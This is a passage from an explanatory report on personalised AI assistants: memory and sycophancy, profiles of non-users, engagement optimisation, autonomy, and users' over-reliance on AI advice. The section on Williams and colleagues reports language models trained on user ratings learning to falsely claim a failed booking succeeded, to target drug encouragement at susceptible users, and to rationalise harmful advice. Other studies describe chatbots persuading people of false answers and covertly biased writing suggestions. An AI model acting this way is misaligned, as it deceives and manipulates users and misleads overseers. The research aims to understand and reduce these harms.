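| Retrieve only memories very similar to the question (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Mixing of contexts fell from 50% to 0%, and sycophancy from 88% to 14% | Failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97% |
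| Have another model choose the memories (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Mixing of contexts fell from 50% to 31%, but sycophancy hardly changed | Failures rose from 19% to 27% |
| Tell the model to use memory only when appropriate (Xiang and colleagues) | Accuracy improved by up to 31.6% when a memory conflicted with evidence | Accuracy on personalised tasks fell by 13% to 21% |
| Store a summary of both sides of the conversation (Bensal and colleagues) | Sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41% to 13% | Recall rose from 73.6% to 75.7% |

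The first row is close to turning memory off. A strict similarity test fails because helpful memories often don't resemble the question. For example, "User is allergic to nuts" has little in common with "What should I bring to the picnic?"

The summary is the most promising because it addresses the cause. It records that the user believed something and that the assistant disagreed, so the model gets the correction along with the mistake. But Bensal and colleagues' version had no way to update old summaries, and they expect it to get worse as contradictions build up over a long history. It would still need a revision step like a GUM's.

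A more specific instruction can also help. Pulipaka and colleagues used software to improve a prompt by trial and error. The resulting prompt told the model to separate directly relevant memories from irrelevant ones and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. It gave a better balance than telling the model to ignore memories unless strictly necessary. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, asking the model "Are you sure?" made matters worse, because models tended to hold more firmly to the answer memory had suggested.

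Jain and colleagues suggest showing users which memories contributed to an answer and letting them reduce personalisation for a particular task, but they didn't test either idea. Both seem worth trying, since a user who sees "based on your view that..." above an answer has a chance to discount it.

Memory has benefits, but researchers have measured them less thoroughly than the harms. Gumbo's best suggestions are one example of the benefits. In ProAgentBench, a record of past habits also helped models predict what kind of help people wanted. When Bensal and colleagues stored correct beliefs in the memory systems, the systems corrected 38% to 43% of the model's wrong answers on science and medicine. They corrected a larger share on moral questions, but GPT-5.2 had initially got only about ten of those wrong.

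None of these studies shows how often memory helps or harms in ordinary use, and its overall value depends heavily on those rates. Suppose memory could improve 10 of a user's next 100 answers, and the assistant uses it well in nine of them. If the assistant also forces an irrelevant detail into 10% of the other 90, it spoils nine answers and improves nine. Memory may still be worth using if the spoiled answers contain a needless reference to the user's dog and one of the improved answers leaves out an ingredient they are allergic to, but it is much harder to justify if the spoiled answers reassure the user about a dangerous medical belief.

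### People who appear in someone else's profile

Users can decide whether these benefits are worth the risks to themselves, but the people they write to don't get that choice. Time reports that Muse builds pages on users' contacts whether or not those contacts use Muse, and Krištopaitytė (2026) writes in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that non-users have no way to opt out.

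Such an assistant is hard to avoid even when few people use one. If 5% of people used one, someone who wrote regularly to 50 people chosen at random would have a 92% chance of writing to at least one user. Several assistants could each build a page about the same person from different emails. Meta says it keeps users' agents separate, which should prevent the pages from being combined, but the person couldn't read or correct any of them.

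An assistant needs some information about other people. It can't arrange lunch with a user's sister without knowing who she is. People have always kept address books and gossiped about their friends, but an assistant can go further, analysing a quarrel every hour and recording who took whose side. The sister may also have described her illness in an email because she trusted her brother to keep it private, and his decision to connect his inbox doesn't mean she would accept an assistant using what she wrote.

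Even the GUM's privacy audit has this weakness. It takes into account whose information is involved, but bases its decision largely on how the *user* normally shares information. If the user talks freely about a friend's divorce, the audit might treat the subject as harmless. Participants flagged only seven of 180 propositions as violating their own privacy preferences, but nobody asked the friends named in them. One participant was surprised to see friends' names there.

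Keeping the profile on the user's own computer, as Shaikh and colleagues recommend, would reduce the risk that a company reads or leaks it, and Meta's planned encryption could also reduce that risk somewhat. Neither would stop the assistant from drawing conclusions about the sister's illness or bringing it up at the wrong moment. A stricter design would store the facts needed for a task, such as her name and when she is free for lunch, and infer nothing else about people who haven't agreed to it. The assistant would then give worse advice about family arguments, which some users would miss.

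## Learning from user behaviour, and the threat to autonomy

Even an accurate profile of a user can't show whether an assistant's help is any good. The assistant therefore records whether the user clicks, accepts a suggestion, dismisses it or rates it, and then does more of whatever got a good response. This works well when the responses reflect what the user wants, but often they don't.

### How a system learns from responses

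A simple learner estimates how likely the user is to accept each kind of suggestion, and adjusts the estimate a little after every response:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (response − old estimate)

The response is 1 if the user accepts the suggestion and 0 if they don't. If the estimate for drafted email replies is 0.5 and the user accepts one, it rises to 0.55. If they ignore the next one, it falls back to about 0.5. The system then favours the suggestions with the highest estimates.

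Social media feeds combine many such predictions. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would reply to a post or stay on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

Language models learn from people's judgments of their replies. Developers usually train a *preference model* to predict these judgments, then train the assistant to write replies that the preference model scores highly. They can also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free and reflect what each user likes.

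As with the dismissed calendar card in the earlier example, these responses can have more than one explanation.

| Response | What the system may conclude | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The user clicks on a headline | They wanted the article | The headline promised something the article didn't contain |
| They send a drafted reply unchanged | The draft was good | They were in a hurry and barely read it |
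| They give an answer a thumbs-up | The answer was useful | It was flattering, or wrong in a way they couldn't see |

Ratings are especially unreliable when people give them before seeing the results. Someone might give tax advice a thumbs-up in April and receive a penalty because of it in October, but few people would go back to change the rating.

### When more engagement makes people worse off

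*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces a mathematical model of online platforms with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

In the model, a user has two sets of preferences. "System 1" is impulsive and responds only to the current item, while "system 2" thinks ahead about whether staying is worthwhile. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as what the person really wants.

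Suppose the items are videos. At first, the user benefits from watching. After each video, there is a probability *q* that they still want more, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average. Each video is worth *v* to them, but takes time they could have spent on something worth *W*. Once they have had enough, they gain nothing more from watching, but each video still has a probability *p* of drawing them into another. They watch *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted videos on average, and lose *W* on each. This gives

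welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If their expected welfare is negative, they don't open the app at all.

Suppose *q* is 0.9, *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1. The third column of the table shows what happens if the videos become more compelling but no better. In the last column, they also improve, with *v* rising by 0.04 for every 10-point increase in *p*.

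| Chance that a video draws the user into another (*p*) | Videos watched | Welfare if the videos are only more compelling | Welfare if they are also better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company that measured only viewing would consider the change from 10 videos to 14 a success, even if the user's welfare had fallen from 5 to 1. Viewing would also rise to 14, but with welfare rising to 7, if *p* stayed at zero and the videos held the user's interest for longer, with *q* at about 0.93. The company couldn't tell these cases apart from session length alone.

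If the videos become more compelling but no better, viewing peaks at 15 videos, when *p* is about 83% and the user's welfare is exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can change only *p*, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. Any further increase in *p* makes the user quit abruptly, which would baffle a company that had seen engagement rise steadily until then.

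The last column shows that moderately compelling videos can make people better off if they are also more enjoyable. The effect of a feature such as autoplay also depends on the content, just as automatic refills do less harm with salad than with chips.

The platform in this model tries to make its users happy and harms them only because it misinterprets their behaviour. A company that earns money from each extra minute people spend on its platform would have less reason to correct the mistake. The model may also understate the harm, because it assumes people can predict whether a visit will be worthwhile. Someone who always expects to watch one video could keep returning to an app that makes them worse off. The model can't show how common any of this is.

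### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what people said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their personalised feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

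Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the chronological tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and made readers feel worse about people on the other side of politics.

Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. So the algorithm increased use even though it selected political tweets that people wanted less. This supports Kleinberg and colleagues' basic point, but the conflict between what people used and what they wanted was mostly limited to politics. Across all tweets, the algorithm was a little better than chronological order at showing people what they wanted, and readers felt slightly happier as well as angrier.

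The researchers then used each person's answers to re-rank their 20 or so tweets. The new top ten was less angry and less hostile, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Giving people what they ask for could therefore narrow the views they see. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, they greatly reduced that hostility without showing people more from their own side.

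The re-ranking had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so it may not show what a platform could do with millions. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. And the algorithm influenced even the chronological feed, since in the later experiment on X, the algorithmic feed changed whom people followed.

### Changing the user instead of serving them

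A system that learns from behaviour can improve its results by finding things the user likes, or by changing the user into someone who is easier to please or to keep.

Suppose a news app shows someone ten stories a day. They open four when the stories are varied and three when most are about crime. But after two weeks of crime stories they become anxious about their neighbourhood, and from then on they open six a day.

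| Stories opened | Varied stories | Mostly crime stories |
|---|---|---|
| First 14 days | 56 | 42 |
| First 90 days | 360 | 498 |

A learner that maximises clicks over two weeks would choose varied stories, but one that maximises clicks over 90 days would choose crime stories, because later clicks more than make up for those lost early on if the reader changes. The app can learn to make people anxious without anyone programming it to, if it tries enough sequences of stories to find which produces the most clicks.

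Researchers have studied this incentive in recommender systems, including in work led by Micah Carroll. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) review the proposed solutions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* and doubt that any is sufficient without unrealistic assumptions.

One difficulty is deciding which preferences to respect. After three months of a news feed that makes them more afraid, a reader may sincerely say they want crime news, so asking them won't reveal the problem. Judging the feed by what they wanted at the start would reveal it, but would also count against a music service that gradually taught someone to enjoy jazz. The music service seems acceptable because most people would be happy to know in advance that their taste would change this way, whereas few would agree to become more afraid so that they would read more news.

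### Language models that learned to manipulate

Williams and colleagues tested whether language models would learn to manipulate users when trained on user ratings. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one test, the assistant tried to book a ticket but its booking tool failed. The simulated user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when the assistant admitted it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another test, users were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded the assistant for agreeing, so it learned to encourage them.

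The researchers then made only 2% of users in the second test respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and to encourage only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This was the most effective way to get good ratings from both groups. It was ordinary personalisation, and its effectiveness made it dangerous. An assistant with a long-term profile, such as Muse's notes on which nudges work on whom, would have much more information to use.

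Such targeting is hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target those users.

The remedies were disappointing. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some cases. In the booking test, the model stopped lying about the booking but learned to discourage people from travelling, which is harder to recognise as manipulation.

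When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A developer who checked that reasoning for bad intentions could easily have found it reassuring.

These experiments used small models from 2024, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The researchers acknowledged that one test, in which people enjoyed a harmful activity and then rated the assistant more highly, was unrealistic. The experiments show that a model can learn to exploit a few people if their ratings reward it for doing so, but they don't measure how often real users give such ratings.

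### What makes a choice someone's own

Autonomy is a person's ability to form and act on their own goals without being steered in ways they would reject. Philosophers disagree about what makes a goal a person's own.

Philosophers who follow Harry Frankfurt hold that people act autonomously when they endorse the desires that move them. Someone who keeps scrolling while wishing they didn't want to is not acting autonomously in this sense, and neither is the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model who has had enough but watches another video. However, if the news app's reader has come to be glad of their appetite for crime stories, that reader counts as autonomous on this view.

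Historical accounts of autonomy, such as John Christman's, add a condition about how the person acquired the desire. If the reader would reject the desire on learning how the app had produced it, the desire isn't fully their own. This condition addresses the news app case, but it can be hard to apply because upbringing, friends and advertising influence everyone's desires.

Joseph Raz put more weight on a person's circumstances. In his view, autonomy requires an adequate range of options and independence from coercion and manipulation. A feed that hides most of what is available could therefore reduce someone's autonomy even if they like everything it shows them.

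*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, defines disempowerment in a way that can be applied to conversations with a chatbot. Under this definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. For example, suppose someone who wants to protect a forest asks an AI to write to the council. If the letter fails to express that view, their action doesn't match their values, even though they know the facts and still care about the forest.

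The definition doesn't count every kind of dependence as harmful. People who use GPS may lose the ability to navigate by the stars, but they can still go where they want. Taking a doctor's advice isn't necessarily disempowering either.

### When a nudge helps

A *nudge* makes one choice more likely without removing the others or making them much more expensive. For example, a phone might suggest at 10 p.m. that its owner put it away, because the owner has said they want more sleep. An app that has learned that the same person rarely objects to anything late at night might wait until 10 p.m. to suggest renewing a subscription.

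Both nudges use similar information about the user and are easy to refuse, but only the first serves a goal the user chose. The first would work just as well if the system explained it honestly by saying "You asked me to help you get to bed", whereas saying "You usually give in when you're tired" would ruin the second. Users would probably reject a nudge that works only while they don't know the reason for it.

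Other cases are less clear. A health app might suggest a walk to someone who never asked for exercise advice. Most people would find this harmless if the app explained its reasons and stopped when asked, though it would still be acting on a guess about what the user values. Even a stated goal can go out of date. Someone who wanted more sleep on Monday may have a good reason to stay up on Friday, and an assistant that keeps reminding them to go to bed would be holding them to a plan they have given up.

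### An assistant that holds people to their own goals

*State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes INA, an assistant built around goals that users state themselves. At the start of a session, the user types an intention such as "study". INA can then ask up to two questions to make this more specific, for example which subject they are studying and what materials they will use.

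Every two seconds, a language model compares the screen with the user's stated intention and assigns a distraction score from 0 to 1. If the score stays at 0.5 or above for four seconds, INA displays a small message to check whether the user wants to return to the task. It repeats the message every 30 seconds while the distraction continues, and displays praise when the user returns. The user can mark any message as wrong, and the model then generates a correction for its own later use.

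This is more flexible than blocking a list of websites, because YouTube may distract one person while another uses it to watch a lecture. The user's goal doesn't have to be productive. If they say they want to rest and watch videos, INA treats opening a work document as the distraction.

Twenty-two students and job seekers spent one week with INA, one with a simple reminder, and one with software that only recorded their activity, in random order. The reminder asked for their intention and repeated it every 25 minutes.

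| | INA | Simple reminder | Recording only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time off task, as estimated by a language model | 10.4% | 16.6% | Not measured |
| How well activity matched intention, out of 5 | 4.44 | 4.23 | Not measured |
| Feeling of being absorbed in the work, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.34 | 2.90 |
| Freedom from disruption, out of 5 | 3.09 | 3.91 | 3.91 |

The fall in time off task was nearly four minutes per hour. But the researchers measured it with the same scoring method that triggered INA's messages, so the fall may partly reflect people learning to avoid triggering them. Participants' own ratings are better evidence, and they improved less. People also didn't rate INA as significantly more supportive than the simple reminder. Much of the benefit may come from just stating an intention, since 77% of participants said in interviews that typing one for the simple reminder had helped.

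INA made people more focused but also interrupted them more, and 41% complained about disruption. False alarms could explain some of the disruption. On a test set in which people were off task almost half the time, about 96% of INA's distraction warnings were correct. If people are off task only 10% of the time, the same false-alarm rate would make nearly a quarter of the warnings wrong. Participants in the field study rated few of INA's messages, but they marked 31% of those as incorrect.

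INA also needs access to everything on the screen. About half the participants mentioned privacy concerns, and one turned INA off when making payments. Still, the study provides some evidence that close monitoring can support autonomy when users set the goal, can see why the assistant is interrupting, and can stop it with one button. All participants had reported at least moderate trouble with distraction, and most wanted help with it, so the same messages would probably be less welcome from software that an employer installed.

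### Disempowerment in real conversations

INA's users decided what they wanted before the assistant got involved, but people who ask a chatbot whether to leave their partner may be asking it to decide for them. To find out how common this is, Sharma and colleagues had language models classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. The researchers mostly measured whether a conversation *could* disempower the user, because a transcript rarely shows what the user values or what they do afterwards.

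| Type of disempowerment | Severe example | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user relies on the AI to decide what is right | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many personal decisions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

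These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 a day in the most common severe category. Moderate cases are much more common than severe ones. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

False beliefs most often came from the AI agreeing with the user, and rarely from outright fabrication. Some people repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic interest and used them with little or no change. A few later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

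The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with at least moderate potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it were rated well below average. Ratings can therefore correct a model when people notice the harm and come back to report it, but people usually don't notice when they have adopted a false belief.

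This is the kind of feedback Williams and colleagues had to simulate, and it suggests their concern was reasonable. But it doesn't show that people liked the disempowering parts of these conversations, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how users would have rated a different answer.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write as many as 32 replies to each of 360 difficult prompts, then used the preference model to pick the best. Choosing replies this way made little difference to how often they were disempowering. Such a model seems safer to train on than raw ratings, but it wouldn't remove the problem.

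In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was newer models, more trusting users or a change in who gave ratings. The figures are also approximate. Claude's classifications fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. Because the researchers looked at each conversation separately, they would have missed anyone who regretted the advice and never mentioned it to the chatbot again.

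### What EU law requires

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems from using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems from exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation with the same actual or likely results. These bans could plausibly cover an assistant that learned to encourage vulnerable people to take drugs, but probably not an app that keeps people watching for half an hour longer than they meant to.

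The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It also restricts advertising based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. Platforms may not use profiling to target advertisements at children, or use sensitive data such as health or religion to target anyone.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommendation system that doesn't use profiling. This version doesn't have to be the default, and it can still favour whatever is most popular.

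EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the rule on manipulative interfaces applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. A personal assistant that talks only to its owner would probably not count as an online platform, so the rule would not cover it, though general consumer law still prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices.

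On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act to close this gap. It would ban deceptive and manipulative design by any business with an online interface for consumers, and add a list of designs that would always be illegal. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for some widespread violations.

The proposal would also extend the limits on profiled advertising beyond online platforms. The ban on targeting children would apply only when a business knew with reasonable certainty that someone was a child, and the business wouldn't have to collect more data to find out. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising doesn't include one.

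Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the recent KIDS Act proposal are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, users would be able to turn off addictive features.

*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives this criticism some support. A person who has had enough but can't stop watching is unlikely to look for a setting, so an off switch would mainly help people who used it before they started watching. Turning the features off by default would protect more people, and those who wanted them could still turn them on.

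None of these new rules is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on the text, and the Act would apply 12 months after it entered into force.

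## How far users trust what the system suggests

An assistant can pursue the goals its user chose and still get the facts wrong. The harm this does depends on whether the user notices. *Over-reliance* means accepting a suggestion that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting one that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes reliance as appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

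The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong suggestions that users accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right suggestions that they reject. Suppose a system makes 100 suggestions, 80 of which are right, and users who reject a suggestion and decide for themselves are right 70% of the time.

| | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct decisions |
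|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0% | 100% | 80 |
| Trusting user | 76 | 15 | 5% | 75% | 82.3 |
| Cautious user | 60 | 5 | 25% | 25% | 84.5 |
| Accepts half at random | 40 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 75 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 70 |

The cautious user does slightly better than the trusting one, despite rejecting 20 correct suggestions. But caution helps only if the user can spot the wrong suggestions. Someone who rejects half of all suggestions at random does worse than someone who accepts them all.

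If *u* is the under-reliance rate and *o* is the over-reliance rate, the number of correct decisions is

94 − 24*u* − 14*o*

A percentage point of under-reliance (rejecting right suggestions) loses more correct decisions than a point of over-reliance (accepting wrong ones), because right suggestions are four times as common as wrong ones. A warning that cuts over-reliance by 30 percentage points adds 4.2 correct decisions, but if it also raises under-reliance by 20 points, that removes 4.8, for a net loss of 0.6.

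The result also depends on what happens after a rejection. When a question has only two possible answers, rejecting the suggestion means choosing the other one. The trusting user would then get 81 decisions right and the cautious user 75.

People relied on automation too much or too little long before language models. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called these problems misuse and disuse. Researchers also call over-reliance on a machine's output *automation bias*. In one case of misuse, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed and the crew didn't step in, so the ship drifted off course for a day and ran aground. In a case of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which often occur because designers forget how rare the real problem is. An assistant that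 offers help too often could lose its users' trust for the same reason.

### Why people accept wrong suggestions

Checking a system's suggestions takes effort. Someone who asks for a summary of a 40-page contract can check the summary properly only by reading the contract, which is the work they wanted to avoid. If mistakes are rare and do little harm, it can be sensible not to check.

Language models also write wrong answers as smoothly as right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions that fewer than half of an earlier group had got right. When a model's answer came without an explanation or sources, they agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers but only 67.2% of right ones. They were also more confident after seeing a wrong answer and spent less time on the question. The researchers attributed this to their deliberately hard questions,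 so wrong answers probably aren't more convincing in general. But people may have little chance of spotting a mistake on a subject they find difficult.

An answer already on the screen can stop people from asking whether they know enough to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that their AI model almost always got wrong.

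In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 32% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 2%. In another, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it would in an anticipatory interface, people declined 35% of the questions without AI and 1% with it. In a third, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 when AI was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

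Financial incentives helped a little. When participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, those who were automatically shown the AI's answer declined 7% of the questions instead of 1%, and their share of correct answers rose from 7% to 14%. They were still far more willing to answer than people without AI.

These experiments make trust look worse than it is, because the advice was deliberately wrong. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, all of them failed the hardest question but were often right on the others. If the advice had been right 80% of the time, people who accepted it would have done much better than the 28% they got right alone.

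### Whether people learn from a system's record

Users who see a product's suggestions repeatedly might learn how reliable it is, but they might also stop checking after a run of good suggestions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues studied both possibilities in four experiments.

In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot built on GPT-4.5. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to defend. Depending on the student's group, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it disagreed with the student on a question they had been unsure about. After each conversation, the student learned the correct answer.

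| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Students who adopted its answer in the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

The students learned from the chatbot's record, but most still deferred to a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row. They were unsure enough that about 40% might have switched by chance, so the chatbot's influence was smaller than the 61% suggests, though still statistically significant.

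The chatbot that had always been right persuaded 96% of students to accept a false answer in the fifth conversation. Its success rate at changing students' minds had risen from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth, which fits the idea that a run of good advice makes people less careful. However, across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that trust tended to start high and fall when people saw mistakes, so good advice may do more to preserve trust than to create it.

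Without feedback, people didn't learn which chatbot to trust. A consistently wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time, and a consistently right one only 38%. Being reliable didn't make the second chatbot more persuasive, which is as much a problem as people's trust in the first.

Ordinary users rarely get such prompt feedback. They mostly ask about things they don't know, and they may not find out for months whether career or financial advice was any good. A product could supply some of this feedback itself. A travel assistant, for example, could compare the journey times it predicted last month with how long the trips took, though a similar check would be much harder for advice about a marriage.

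The chatbot in these experiments was used to try to persuade people, sometimes of something false, which most assistants aren't designed to do. But flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion, and some assistants become more sycophantic when they have a memory of the user. In the experiment that compared advisers, people also accepted the language model's answer more often than another person's (83% vs. 65%).

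### Does personalisation make people more trusting?

An assistant that knows a user's job and hobbies might seem more competent even if its advice is no better. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) reviews earlier research that links personalisation to greater trust in health advice, product recommendations and other services. Some of this research measured whether people *felt* that a service was personalised. People who already like a service may be more likely to feel that way, so those findings don't show that personalisation caused the trust.

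Two experiments from 2026 varied the personalisation and found little effect. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, a second group's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no personal information.

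People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them rate the chatbot as more competent. Ratings rose by about the same amount in all three groups over the five days, so people came to think more highly of the chatbot simply by using it. This is slightly worrying, because five days is hardly long enough to find out whether relationship advice works.

At the end, participants judged the chatbot's ideas for new uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. Personalisation made no significant difference to how many impossible ideas they accepted. Participants whose chatbot had a memory accepted about 0.5 more plausible ideas on average. This result came from an exploratory analysis, but it would mean less under-reliance if it holds up.

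On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. But the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions about personalising answers may have caused the difference.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to decide on a subject they knew nothing about. They had to approve or reject a budget that experts had recommended setting aside for the risks of a flood-barrier project in an imaginary city. After they decided, an assistant built on GPT-5.4 gave them reasons to think the experts were exaggerating. For some people, it explained the same arguments with analogies from their work or hobbies. For some, it also added praise and emojis.

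The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Tailoring the explanations without making the assistant warmer reduced its effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100. The warm, tailored version did about as well as the plain one. Neither warmth nor tailoring significantly changed trust or people's final decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of the people who had approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant.

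The budget had no correct answer, so these reversals are evidence of influence but not of over-reliance. The tailoring was also superficial, since an analogy about gardening doesn't make an argument about flood barriers fit the user's needs any better. Yazan and colleagues note that in an earlier study, personalisation raised trust when it matched product recommendations to what people wanted.

Other kinds of personalisation seem riskier. Clarifying questions led people to accept faulty recommendations more often, and when a system personalised what it showed people, they became overconfident about fictional aliens they had hardly seen.

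### Suggestions that change the writer's opinion

Over-reliance is harder to define when someone is writing an opinion, because there is no correct answer, but a suggestion can still affect what they think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while the others saw GPT-3's suggestions for how to continue whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. Hidden instructions made the model favour social media for one group and criticise it for another.

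People who wrote posts with a model's suggestions were about twice as likely to argue for the position those suggestions supported as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had received suggestions favourable to social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Critical suggestions shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction.

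Laziness explains only part of the model's influence. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and took only 11.5% entirely from the model. People who finished quickly followed the suggested opinion most closely in their posts, but those who spent four to six minutes on about five sentences followed it too. Even when the suggestions opposed their own views, only 30% of participants noticed that they were one-sided, and more than half called them reasonable and balanced.

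Jakesch and colleagues asked people about their earlier opinions only after they had finished writing, which weakened the experiment. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by a team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, with 2,582 participants in all. In the second, the researchers avoided this problem by recording participants' opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with suggestions moved towards the model's side, while those of people who wrote without them didn't.

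In the first experiment, about standardised tests in schools, opinions moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. A plain list of the model's arguments had less effect, so receiving them while writing seems to matter. People may work out what they think partly from what they have just written. But opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions, which fits this explanation only if reading the suggestions changed what they wrote in their own words.

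*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible reason why the AI's influence is hard to notice. Writers who adapt a suggestion keep the AI's framing of the subject but express it in their own tone and add their own experiences and reasoning. The framing may then feel like their own idea.

Warning people about the bias before they wrote, or telling them about it immediately afterwards, made no difference. That is discouraging because a warning is the easiest remedy to add to a product.

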